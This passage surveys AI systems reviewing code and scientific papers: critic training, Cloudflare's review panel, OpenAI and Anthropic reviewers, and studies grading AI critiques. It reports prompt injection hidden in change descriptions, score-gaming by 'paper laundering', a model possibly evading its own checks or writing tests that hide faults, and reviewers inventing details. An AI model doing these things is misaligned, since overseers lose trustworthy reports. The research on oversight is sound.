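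*RLAC* (2025) instead uses an outside check on each objection. In one test, a model writes a short biography and a critic picks out a claim that is probably wrong. A separate program, the validator, checks the claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is wrong, the critic gets the reward. Otherwise the writer does, so a persuasive but false objection earns the critic nothing. Both models keep learning, so the critic can adapt as the writer's mistakes change.

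For an 8-billion-parameter model writing eight-sentence biographies, this method raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training raised it to 86.7% but required 5.7 times as many checks. A reward model that scored biographies without checking any facts raised it to only 72.3%. This method's biographies contained slightly fewer correct facts on average than those produced by checking every fact (24.3 against 25.1), so part of its advantage may come from more cautious writing.

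The method can reward a critic only for what the validator can check. For the clinic report, a validator that counts rows could reward the critic for noticing the deleted appointments, but not for asking what a blank outcome means.

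## AI review of code in working organisations

AI review is most common in software development, partly because programmers can check many critiques without relying on anyone's opinion. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions a computer can run, rejects some faulty changes automatically. Tests run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. If an AI reviewer claims that a function fails when a list is empty, an engineer can often test that in a few minutes. Teams also keep earlier versions of their code, so they can usually undo a bad change, including one made because of a false alarm.

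Few other fields have all of these safeguards, and even in software the safeguards have gaps. Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. The clinic script would run without errors while deleting 1,200 appointments, and if the author model also wrote the tests, one of them might require blank outcomes to disappear. Restoring old code doesn't bring back deleted data or make a leaked password secret again, and a team can undo a fault only after noticing it. Still, software is a favourable setting for AI review, and a method that works there may do worse in medicine or law.

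### How Cloudflare's panel works

When Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, tried reviewing code with a single general prompt, the model returned vague suggestions, reports of syntax errors that did not exist, and advice to add error handling to functions that already had it.

In the system the company described in April 2026, software first sorts each proposed change by size. A change of up to ten lines usually gets one general reviewer and a coordinator. Changes of up to 100 lines get a few specialists, and larger ones get all of them. Any change to files that look security-related, such as those handling logins or encryption, gets the full panel regardless of size.

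The seven specialists cover code quality, security, performance, documentation, releases, the company's engineering rules, and the instruction files that teams write for their coding agents. Many of their instructions tell them what to leave out. The security reviewer, for example, may report only problems that are "exploitable or concretely dangerous" and must ignore theoretical risks with unlikely preconditions and problems in code that the change doesn't affect. Cloudflare considers these exclusions the most valuable part of the instructions, because engineers quickly learn to ignore a reviewer that speculates.

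Each specialist labels its findings as critical, a warning or a suggestion. The coordinator, which runs on a more capable model than the specialists, merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative, trivial or wrong. If it is unsure, it can read the source code. It then decides what happens to the change:

- If there are only suggestions, or some warnings without a risk to live services, it approves the change.
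- If several warnings together suggest a pattern of risk, it withdraws any earlier approval.
- If there is a critical finding or a risk to live services, it blocks the change.

An engineer can override a block by writing "break glass" in a comment, for example to release an urgent fix.

When the engineer submits a corrected version, the coordinator receives its previous findings and any replies. If the engineer has written "won't fix", the coordinator treats the finding as settled. If she has written "I disagree", it reads her reasons and either withdraws the finding or replies with a counterargument. An engineer can also try to influence the coordinator by hiding instructions in the change's description, so Cloudflare's software removes text that imitates the formatting of the coordinator's own instructions.

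### A month of reviews

Cloudflare reports that its AI review system completed 131,246 reviews of 48,095 proposed changes between 10 March and 9 April 2026. It reviewed each change 2.7 times on average, because engineers kept submitting corrected versions. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. Reviews cost $1.19 on average, or about $3.25 per change and $156,000 for the month. Reviews of small changes cost $0.20, while reviews with the full panel cost $1.68.

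The reviewers reported 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review. The company gives this breakdown for most of them:

| Reviewer | Findings | Critical | Share critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code quality | 74,898 | 6,460 | 8.6% |
| Documentation | 26,432 | 155 | 0.6% |
| Performance | 14,615 | 65 | 0.4% |
| Security | 11,985 | 484 | 4.0% |
| Engineering rules | 9,654 | 224 | 2.3% |
| Agent instruction files | 6,878 | 18 | 0.3% |
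| Releases | 745 | 19 | 2.6% |

Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share of findings labelled critical, but by the company's own counts the code quality reviewer's share was more than twice as high. The code quality reviewer also produced 87% of all the critical findings in the table. The other roles may still have been useful, since a single security hole can do more harm than a hundred ordinary bugs. The AI reviewers assigned these labels themselves, and the company doesn't report how many findings engineers confirmed. The counts may also include the same fault several times, because the system has to repeat every finding the engineer hasn't fixed.

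Engineers used "break glass" on 288 changes, or 0.6% of the total, a figure Cloudflare is particularly proud of. It is weak evidence that the reviewers were right, because most changes were probably never blocked and so gave engineers nothing to override. If the system blocked 3,000 changes, for instance, engineers overrode nearly 10% of its blocks. Engineers who disagreed with the reviewers could also write "won't fix", or make a needless correction because that was quicker than arguing. Cloudflare doesn't say how many changes the system blocked or how many faults reached live services despite the reviews.

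The company says the system doesn't replace human review. The AI reviewers often don't know why engineers designed software in a certain way. They can notice that a change alters how one program communicates with others, but can't confirm that all the others have been updated. They also miss some faults that occur only when two operations happen in a particular order.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

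OpenAI and Anthropic use their own review agents on nearly all of their code, and both sell them. Trębacz and colleagues report that engineers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the review agent's comments, and that over 80% of reactions to its comments are positive. They also write that fewer approved changes now need a later bug fix, but they give no figures for this.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that an OpenAI model has learned to evade its own checks, because the same model writes and reviews code. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that the coding agent wrote entirely by itself. Of these comments, 46% lead to a further change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written code. The researchers conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on both.

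These percentages can't show whether the reviewer misses the same faults as the AI that wrote the code, because a missed fault produces no comment. A test of recall, the share of known faults that the reviewer finds, gives better evidence. Recall was lower for AI-written code than for human-written code, and it fell faster when the reviewer had less computing power. Weaknesses shared by the reviewer and the AI that wrote the code could explain this, but the faults in AI-written code may also have been harder to find. The test used faults that an earlier AI reviewer had found and people had confirmed, so it left out any that every version of the model misses.

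Anthropic's engineers now produce three times as much code as they did a year earlier. Before the company introduced its reviewing agents, 16% of proposed changes received substantive comments, and now 54% do. The agents report issues on 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and on 31% of changes under 50 lines. A review takes about 20 minutes and typically costs customers $15 to $25, many times the cost of a review at Cloudflare.

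In one case, the agents flagged a one-line change that would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer said they wouldn't have caught it. AI review is well suited to faults like this, which are easy to overlook but obvious once someone points them out.

Anthropic also reports that engineers mark less than 1% of findings as incorrect. This figure could understate the error rate, because engineers may not mark every false alarm, and the company doesn't say how often they do. If they mark only one false alarm in twenty, a 1% rate could mean that 20% of findings are wrong.

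### Why companies put precision first

OpenAI's developers favoured precision over recall because programmers stop using a noisy reviewer. According to a promotional story by OpenAI, engineers at Datadog, which sells monitoring software, ignored earlier AI reviewers that they found too shallow or noisy. Trębacz and colleagues add that even a correct comment can be worse than no comment if it concerns something trivial, such as a spelling mistake in a researcher's private notes.

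When a reviewer's verdicts are used to train an author model, no engineer has to read them, so Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises more false alarms than the reviewer they release. They therefore treat the two as separate tools and warn that a single reviewer used for both purposes could fail at both.

A developer who prefers precision can easily overlook the faults a reviewer misses, because engineers complain about false alarms but not about findings they never see. While reviewing a change to the storage software TrueNAS, Anthropic's agents found an older bug in neighbouring code that kept erasing stored encryption keys. Cloudflare's rule against reporting problems in code that a change doesn't affect might have suppressed that finding. The rule probably also prevents many distracting comments, but without a count of missed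 faults, the company can't tell whether the rule is worthwhile.

### AI comments in public projects

In an independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in the public GitHub discussions of 341 Python projects. Participants marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, compared with 67.2% for Cursor and 54.8% for OpenAI's Codex.

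Developers may have resolved more of Copilot's comments because the changes they called for were easier, so these figures don't rank the three by accuracy. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Most of the rest concerned matters such as documentation or a different way of writing the code. The paper gives December 2023 as the cut-off for the changes it studied but dates the newest agent to December 2024, so it is unclear which period the figures cover.

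*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure in 300 public projects. It counted a proposed code replacement as adopted if the merged code was closer to the proposal than to the original. Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. The rates for suggestions about defects were close to the overall rates, at 16.7% for AI and 53.7% for humans. A developer who fixed the fault in a different way could be counted as rejecting the suggestion.

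The published rates differ so much partly because they measure different things:

| Reviewer | What the researchers or company counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside OpenAI (self-reported) | Comments followed by a code change | 52.7% |
| Anthropic's agents, inside Anthropic (self-reported) | Findings that engineers marked as incorrect | Under 1% |
| Copilot, public projects | Comments marked as resolved | 72.9% |
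| AI reviewers, public projects | Proposed code that developers adopted | 16.6% |
| Human reviewers, same projects | Proposed code that developers adopted | 56.5% |

The AI and human reviewers also wrote different kinds of comments. More than 95% of the AI comments that Zhong and colleagues classified proposed an improvement or reported a defect. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their comments were attempts to understand it, such as questions about why the author had removed something. The blank outcomes in the clinic report warrant that kind of question. But most conversations started by an AI reviewer ended after its first comment.

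An agent reviewed code by an agent in 928 conversations, only 0.3% of the total, and in 94% of those it was reviewing its own work. The figure of 928 is probably an undercount, because the researchers identified authors by their accounts, so AI-written code that a person submitted counted as human.

### Why a rejected comment may be right

Developers reject sound comments for many reasons. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of comments that nobody had marked as resolved. Developers called the suggestion incorrect in 67 of them (14%). In 112 (24%) they explained that the code was that way on purpose, and in another 114 they had accepted the suggestion without marking the comment as resolved. Most unresolved comments aren't in this sample, because 93% of them never received a reply.

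*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 17,500 rejected comments by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer. Developers rejected many technically valid comments because of a deliberate trade-off (23.7%) or personal preference (18.3%). Another 10% were outside the purpose of the change.

Contributors need to know a project's design to reject a suggestion on design grounds. Cynthia and colleagues compared each project's most active fifth of contributors with the rest. In the discussions they read, the most active contributors said the code was intentional 29% of the time, compared with 17% for the others, and accepted the suggestion 19% of the time, compared with 32%. The two groups may have received different comments, but the pattern is consistent with the concern that people who know less about a piece of work are more likely to go along with its AI reviewer.

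### Why an accepted comment may be wrong

Acceptance is equally hard to interpret. If a reviewer's precision is p, the share of its comments that the overseer accepts is:

p × (share of sound comments accepted) + (1 − p) × (share of false alarms accepted)

Suppose an AI reviewer makes 200 comments, of which 150 are sound and 50 are false alarms. An experienced engineer accepts 90% of the sound comments and 10% of the false alarms, or 135 + 5 = 140 comments. A newcomer who can't tell them apart accepts 70% of each, or 105 + 35 = 140. Both accept 70% of the comments, but the newcomer makes 35 needless or harmful changes and the engineer makes five. If only half of the reviewer's comments were sound, the newcomer would still accept 70%, so her acceptance rate doesn't indicate how good the reviewer is.

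Real developers are usually better than this newcomer, but they may still accept a comment they haven't judged, for example because a small change takes less time than a reply or because their code is blocked until they comply. They may also hand the comment to the agent that wrote the code. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI engineers often use Codex to address comments from its own reviewer. If the coding agent and the reviewer share a mistaken belief, the reviewer can raise a false alarm and the agent can change the code unnecessarily without anyone noticing.

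Zhong and colleagues measured code before and after developers adopted a suggestion, and found that AI suggestions increased its size and complexity more than human ones did. That isn't necessarily bad, since adding a missing safety check also makes code longer. But a high acceptance rate could come with code that is harder to maintain.

A company could learn more by having experts recheck a random sample of accepted comments. It could also withhold AI review from randomly chosen low-risk changes and compare how many faults later appear in those changes and in low-risk changes that were reviewed. This would measure the net benefit of AI review, including any harm from bad advice. Such tests are unusually practical for code, because companies handle thousands of changes a month and can link many later faults to the change that caused them.

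### When output doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double the number of pull requests they completed, with unlimited access to AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company was labelling about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

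The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. Human review became less common and more superficial:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the volume of pull requests also grew, the number without human review rose by more than the share in the first row. For every 100 pull requests before, 11 had no human review. Those 100 grew to 310, of which about 99 had no human review, nine times as many.

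The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after an AI-written change. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that there was no harm. These measures miss service failures, faults that nobody has noticed yet, and code that becomes harder to maintain.

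The results also can't show that AI reviewers did the work of the human ones. AI reviewers may have caught the faults that people used to catch. Alternatively, human reviewers may have caught few faults of the kind that lead a team to undo a change, so losing some of their reviews would barely affect this measure. Separating these explanations would have required a group of changes with neither kind of review. The company is also an unusually favourable case, because it was enthusiastic about AI and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

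The decline in human review is less clear elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects by 224 organisations. A person other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no detected AI use, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for pull requests with detected AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. This gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it.

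### What engineers say they understand

Human review protects a company only if the reviewer understands the change. Kerner reported on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders that covers this in more detail. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if people believe human reviewers are overwhelmed.

In the survey, 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before merging it. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written code as well as human-written code, and 58% understood the intent of a change but not every detail. Another 11% mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread.

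These people are professionals, so the problem is often a lack of time or context rather than programming skill. An engineer who skims a 2,000-line change is temporarily a non-expert overseer. She could come to understand the change by reading it more slowly, whereas slower reading wouldn't be enough for the clinic manager to understand a statistical argument.

Although 47% of respondents reported that coding agents review their own code, 74% said that a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This verification mainly protects against false alarms, not against faults that the tool missed.

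Many organisations also lack the records needed to discover such faults. Only 22% of respondents said their organisations track defects that reach users, while 30% said theirs track how many tokens their AI tools consume. Respondents disagreed about who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those asked, 48% named the person who requested the change, and 14% named the person who approved it.

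## AI review of scientific papers

Critiques of scientific papers are usually harder to test than critiques of code. A test may take weeks of laboratory work, so the value of a critique depends more on whether an expert finds it convincing.

Humans wrote most of the papers that AI systems have reviewed for journals and conferences, so these reviews can't show whether an AI reviewer misses the same faults as an AI author. They are still useful for studying AI review of AI output because scientists have graded the critiques one by one, and there seems to be no larger set of expert-graded AI critiques. The papers are also long and specialised, and nobody planted the errors in them.

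### How 45 scientists graded the reviews

Kim, Yoon and colleagues recruited 45 scientists for *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026). The scientists spent 469 hours grading 2,960 critiques of 82 papers. The papers covered the physical, biological and health sciences, and all had appeared in *Nature* or one of its sister journals, most of them in *Nature Communications*.

The researchers had the official human reviews of each paper, and they gave three AI reviewers the same version of the manuscript that the human reviewers had read. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They could open supplementary files and source code, run programs and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. All three had the same instructions and could return at most five critiques per paper, starting with the most significant.

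Scientists with expertise in each paper's field first judged whether the main point of every critique was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether it came with enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Average significance (0–2) | Enough evidence | Correct, highly significant and well supported |
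|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct critiques were more significant on average. About one in seven of GPT-5.2's critiques was incorrect or unclear, compared with one in 13 of the best human reviewer's. GPT-5.2 still scored higher than the best human reviewer on the combined measure in the last column. The other two models scored slightly higher too, but those differences could be due to chance.

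A high percentage is easier to reach with a short list of critiques. The human reviewers averaged 8.8 critiques each, including minor requests, and the AI reviewers averaged 4.2. The scientists gave full marks to 544 critiques by the best human reviewers and 259 by GPT-5.2 (critiques graded by two scientists are counted twice), so an author would have received about twice as many excellent critiques from the best human reviewer.

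GPT-5.2's lead also depends on the ratings of significance, on which the scientists agreed least. For 27 of the papers, two scientists graded every critique independently. They agreed on correctness for 86% of the critiques and on evidence for 88%, but on significance for only 60%. The scientists also knew which reviews came from AI, which may have influenced their grades in either direction.

The scientists called most critiques correct, so they would often have agreed by chance, which makes their 86% agreement rate less reassuring. The published counts imply that 165 of the 908 critiques were rejected by at least one of the two scientists, but only about 36 by both. Experts in the right field therefore often disagreed about which critiques were false alarms, and a non-expert overseer has to make the same distinction with less knowledge.

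### What the AI reviewers found

Of the AI critiques, 74% matched a point that a human reviewer of the same paper had raised, and the other 26% were new. The scientists judged 82% of the new critiques correct, compared with 84% of the rest, but considered a slightly smaller share of the new ones highly significant.

AI reviewers made many of their best discoveries in source code, which human reviewers seldom read. One scientist admitted to not checking code regularly because it takes too long. A neuroscience paper described 1,000 random repetitions of a test, but an AI reviewer found that the program ran only 68 fixed ones. In another paper's code, an AI reviewer found a comment suggesting that a supposedly wireless device couldn't transmit data quickly enough. The scientist who graded this critique wrote that the paper's core data would be wrong if the code was right.

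The AI reviewers also caught statistical mistakes, such as choosing a model by its score on the data reserved for the final test. Some of their critiques went beyond contradictions within a paper. One paper argued that researchers had underestimated the combined effect of the pandemic and extreme temperatures on deaths. Gemini objected that the most vulnerable people might already have died of Covid-19, in which case the paper could be overestimating deaths from heat and cold.

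The models may have been trained on some of the 82 papers and their human reviews, which would have given them an unfair advantage. All the papers had been published by late 2025, and journals had made the reviews public. Blocking the publishers' sites during the experiment could not remove anything the models had already learned from these texts.

### Typical mistakes

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' written comments and found 260 about weaknesses of the AI reviewers. Five kinds made up almost three quarters of them:

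| Weakness | Comments |
|---|---|
| Treating accepted practice in the field as a fault | 54 |
| Being too harsh or demanding work outside the paper's scope | 46 |
| Claiming that something is missing when the paper contains it | 37 |
| Repeating another AI reviewer's point | 28 |
| Being vague, long-winded or unclear about what to change | 24 |

GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not including enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist who graded this criticism agreed with it but considered it irrelevant because teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material internally. Claude requested brain recordings from electrodes implanted in healthy volunteers, which no ethics committee would normally allow.

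An AI reviewer can have the facts right but exaggerate how much they matter. Non-experts find such critiques hard to reject because each is reasonable by general scientific standards. Similarly, developers in public software projects rejected many valid AI comments because the developers had made deliberate trade-offs.

However, a field's accepted practice can be wrong. One scientist dismissed a demand for more statistical rigour partly because machine learning researchers no longer care much about it. An outsider who ignores the custom may be right to object, so some of the 54 comments could describe good critiques that specialists didn't want to hear.

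A claim that something is missing from a paper is much easier to check. Claude wrote that a paper on air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the correction was in the paper's fifth equation, with several lines of explanation. An overseer could have found it by searching the manuscript for the word "calibration", without understanding the equation. Kim and colleagues think such errors occur because an AI reviewer working through many files has to summarise its earlier reading and loses details.

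Rarer mistakes included citing research that appeared after the manuscript (nine comments) and misquoting the authors or inventing details (five). In one case, Gemini misquoted a sentence and then criticised the authors for the claim it contained.

### Critiques that the scientists did not check

Some scientists approved critiques they were not able to judge. One graded a critique of a genetics analysis as correct, while writing that they were not an expert on analysing such data but that "this critique seems valid to me". Others accepted points about code they had not read, or had read only in part.

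Another scientist asked Claude Opus 4.6 to check one of Gemini's critiques instead of inspecting the code behind it, and Claude confirmed the critique. The same scientist used Claude Code to check three more critiques. A Claude model had written one of them, so that check was hardly independent.

Only a handful of comments describe this, so it probably had little effect on the overall results. But comments were optional, so nobody knows how often scientists did the same without mentioning it. These were qualified researchers taking part in a study of review quality, and they had more time and more reason to be careful than a busy manager does.

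Kim and colleagues then tested whether AI systems could take over the grading. On correctness, the best AI judge agreed with the scientists 88% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists agreed with each other. The researchers therefore built an automatic benchmark in which an AI judge applies the same three criteria. Its results for the three original models differ considerably from the scientists' grades:

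| AI reviewer | Critiques with full marks from scientists | Critiques with full marks from the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

The benchmark covers 78 of the papers and uses newly written reviews, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of almost 29 percentage points for GPT-5.2. The AI judge seems more lenient than the scientists, particularly towards some models. Kim and colleagues list leniency towards technically detailed critiques among its failures. The judge's high average agreement with the scientists doesn't rule out leniency, because a judge that approves nearly everything will usually agree with scientists who approve most things.

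The benchmark is more useful for measuring recall, which is the share of the human reviewers' best critiques that the AI reviewer also raises. GPT-5.4 raised 27% of these when limited to five critiques and 42% when limited to 15, although it wrote only about seven on average under the higher limit. The AI judge found no loss of quality. Letting a reviewer write more critiques is an easy way to find more faults, and a developer could try it before adding another reviewer.

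### Three developers, similar reviews

The three AI reviewers came from different companies, so their reviews also show how much variety a cross-model panel provides. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of critiques from different reviewers of the same paper and counted a match if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers matched, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers and 5% of pairs from one human and one AI reviewer.

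Part of the sixfold difference comes from the length of the reviews. Two typical AI reviews with four critiques each form 16 pairs of critiques, and 21% of these is about three matches. Two typical human reviews with nine critiques each form 81 pairs, and 3.4% of these is also about three matches. Two AI reviewers therefore share most of their critiques, while two human reviewers share about a third, so by this rough estimate AI reviewers overlap two or three times as much.

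The smaller percentages are also uncertain. GPT-5.4 compared the 65,704 pairs because there were too many to compare by hand. In a test on 164 pairs, it wrongly matched about 3% of the pairs that were different. When only 3% of pairs truly match, about half of the matches it reports will be false. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the true figure for pairs of one human and one AI reviewer could still be from 0.3% to 9%.

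A second measure avoids the problem of length by counting how many of the human reviewers' points the AI reviewers also raised. One AI reviewer raised 27% of them, and all three together raised 46%. If their misses had been independent, the three would have raised about 61%. They did better on the human critiques that received full marks, but still missed 41% of those.

Together, the three AI reviewers criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that human reviewers had criticised, but they often didn't identify the same problem. An overseer who only compared which figures and sections the reviewers mentioned would greatly overestimate how well the three AI reviewers could replace human ones. All three models had the same instructions, so assigning them roles might have made their reviews more varied. Replacing just one human reviewer with an AI reviewer hardly reduced variety.

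### AI at three conferences

Kim and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 researchers in 111 countries, in which over half said they had used AI tools while reviewing. Machine learning conferences, which receive tens of thousands of papers a year, have tried several ways of organising the use of AI in reviewing.

At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomised trial that covered more than 20,000 reviews. An AI system read human reviewers' drafts and suggested ways to make their comments more specific and easier to act on. According to Kim and colleagues, the trial showed that such feedback can make reviews more informative. Because the trial assigned feedback at random, it is stronger evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of people who chose to use AI with people who didn't. But a more informative review is not necessarily more accurate, since a reviewer who has misunderstood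 a paper could use the suggestions to explain the misunderstanding more clearly.

The organisers of AAAI-26 had an AI system review all 22,977 submissions to the main track. In surveys, authors and programme committee members said they found the AI reviews useful, and they preferred them to human reviews on some points, including technical accuracy. This is compatible with the grades from the *Nature* papers, where the AI reviewers were less accurate than the best human reviewer but at least as accurate as the worst. Authors can easily recognise when a review misreads their paper, but it is harder for them to notice a fault that both they and the AI reviewer missed.

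ICML 2026 randomly assigned papers and reviewers to one of two policies, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited use. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) reports that the permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer and left scores and decisions almost unchanged. The trial compared policies rather than actual use, so it would understate the effect of AI if some reviewers ignored the ban or didn't use AI when allowed. The critiques could also have changed even though the scores barely did.

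### The case against automated reviews

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's AI systems should not write reviews of papers. It compares human and AI reviews from ICLR 2026 and makes two main objections.

AI reviewers agree too much, both about a single paper and across different papers, which researchers have called a hivemind effect. Authors can also easily manipulate AI scores. When the researchers asked a language model to rewrite papers, a practice they call paper laundering, AI reviewers gave the new versions significantly higher scores, although the rewrites changed the style and not the science.

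Paper laundering is a particular problem for AI output because an author model can rewrite text with little effort. A manager who asks it to revise a report until the score improves may get the same analysis in better prose. This objection applies less directly to critiques. Polishing the report would not stop the script from deleting 1,200 appointments, and an AI reviewer that reads the script could still notice the problem. Scores are also unreliable in other ways. In *PeerCheck*, Chen and colleagues changed them by assigning the reviewer a different role.

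Baumann and colleagues add that solving both problems would not be enough to justify automation. They want human scientific judgement to stay at the centre of peer review, partly because scientists will need it more as AI systems produce more research.

### Reviews that repeat each other

The first objection needs careful measurement, because two reviews can sound alike without raising the same problem. Gusev points out that studies comparing whole reviews, including the one by Baumann and colleagues, mix wording with content. He instead had an AI model extract every problem from each review and group the ones that matched. For two reviews of the same paper, he calculated:

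overlap = problems that both reviews raise / problems in the shorter review

If one review raises six problems, the other raises nine, and they share one, the overlap is 1/6, or 17%.

Gusev applied this to almost 300,000 reviews for ICLR 2020 through ICLR 2027. Average overlap rose from 12.0% for ICLR 2026 to 21.3% for ICLR 2027, whose reviews became public in late 2026. Overlap also rose at two other machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and at the F1000 and PLOS journals.

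| ICLR averages | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems per review | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Problems that two reviews share | 0.61 | 1.10 |
| Different problems in three reviews | 19.9 | 19.0 |
| New problems that a third review adds | 6.12 | 5.46 |

The overlap between reviews almost doubled, but three reviews together found only about 5% fewer problems, and the third reviewer still mostly raised new points. The increase matters more to an editor who counts how many reviewers made the same complaint, because the editor may mistake repetition for independent confirmation when two reviewers used similar models.

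Gusev used a detector of AI-written text to investigate the cause. Two reviews of the same paper overlapped more when the detector flagged both than when it flagged neither, by 4.5 percentage points at ICLR in 2026 and 2027 and by 5.4 points across five journal sources. Wording explains only a small part of this difference. When an AI model rewrote older human reviews without changing their points, their overlap rose by less than one percentage point.

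AI use may not account for the whole increase. The overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%. If overlap had risen by that amount for every pair, the total increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3. Gusev attributes the remaining 5.6 points to flagged reviews, but calls this an accounting exercise, not an estimate of what AI caused. The detector also flagged 39.5% of human reviews that an AI model had only polished, so a flag doesn't show whether a reviewer used AI to improve the grammar or to read the paper.

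People checked how well the AI model extracted problems, but only other AI models checked how it grouped them. Those models disagreed about the level of overlap, though all found an increase. Gusev discloses that AI models wrote all of the study's code and text under supervision, so readers face a version of the problem the study describes.

### Criticism from the appendix

AI reviewers may resemble each other partly because they read papers differently from people. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, for an ordinary conference review, then had the same model trace each critique to a section of the paper. For 200 submissions to ICLR 2027, 62% of the AI critiques drew at least partly on the appendix, which usually contains supporting details. In human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024,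 the figure was 8.4%.

Most of the AI critiques in question also concerned the main text. Only 14% relied on the appendix alone, compared with 4% of human critiques. Long appendices also explain some of the difference, because the researchers chose recent papers with at least 15 pages of appendix, while the minimum for older papers was ten. If the main text of a recent paper takes up ten pages, at least 60% of the paper is appendix, so a reviewer that paid equal attention to every page would produce a figure close to 62%.

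The researchers complain that AI reviewers treat all pages alike. When critiquing the appendix, the AI reviewers tended to focus on small statistical details or ask for more experiments. They almost never challenged the opening pages, where authors explain why a problem matters, though human reviewers often did. Newer models seem worse in this respect. Less than 30% of GPT-5's critiques involved the appendix, compared with about 60% to 70% for its successors.

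Checking the appendix can also be valuable, since serious faults may be hidden there. A paper about the twelve clinics would probably mention deleting blank outcomes only in a note on data processing. Ghosh and colleagues show where the critiques came from but didn't ask experts how many were right. An overseer who receives a long list of appendix problems should therefore check whether any would change the conclusion, rather than dismiss the list. She should also remember that the AI reviewers may not have questioned the purpose of the work.

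Reviews submitted by people have begun to show the same pattern. For years, between 6% and 11% of their critiques involved the appendix, but the share rose from 11.3% for ICLR 2026 to 27.6% for ICLR 2027. This increase coincides with the rise in overlap that Gusev measured. Both changes are consistent with more reviewers copying points from similar models, though neither study observed reviewers at work.

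### Human reviews are also unreliable

Defenders of AI review can reply that critics hold it to a standard that human reviewers don't meet. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. If each had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, it would have rejected about 75% of the papers that the other accepted, so the decisions were more consistent than chance but still very noisy. *ReviewerToo* measures how often an AI reviewer matches a conference's decisions, and this noise limits what that measure can show.

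The low overlap between human reviewers has a similar drawback. Only 26% of one human reviewer's critiques of a *Nature*-family paper matched another's, so each reviewer brought a different perspective but missed most of what the other raised. Some human reviewers were also careless. About a fifth of the critiques by the worst human reviewers were incorrect or unclear. On one paper, a scientist noted that both an AI reviewer and a human reviewer had failed to consult the authors' earlier work.

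Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) explain in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* why better reviewers alone may not solve this. Reviewing takes a lot of time and brings little reward, which encourages superficial reviews. Nobody can verify at the time of review whether a paper is novel or important, though anyone can check whether it reports all its results. AI reviewers have the same problem because they learn from past human reviews, which contain no verified answers to these questions. Similarly, the scientists who graded the *Nature* papers agreed far less about significance than about correctness.

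Wang and colleagues propose that the person or system that writes a critique should not also turn it into a recommendation to accept or reject. Someone else should first check whether the critique is clear and well supported, and the paper's authors should be able to challenge it. For an AI panel, this would mean checking each critique before the overseer uses it to make a decision.

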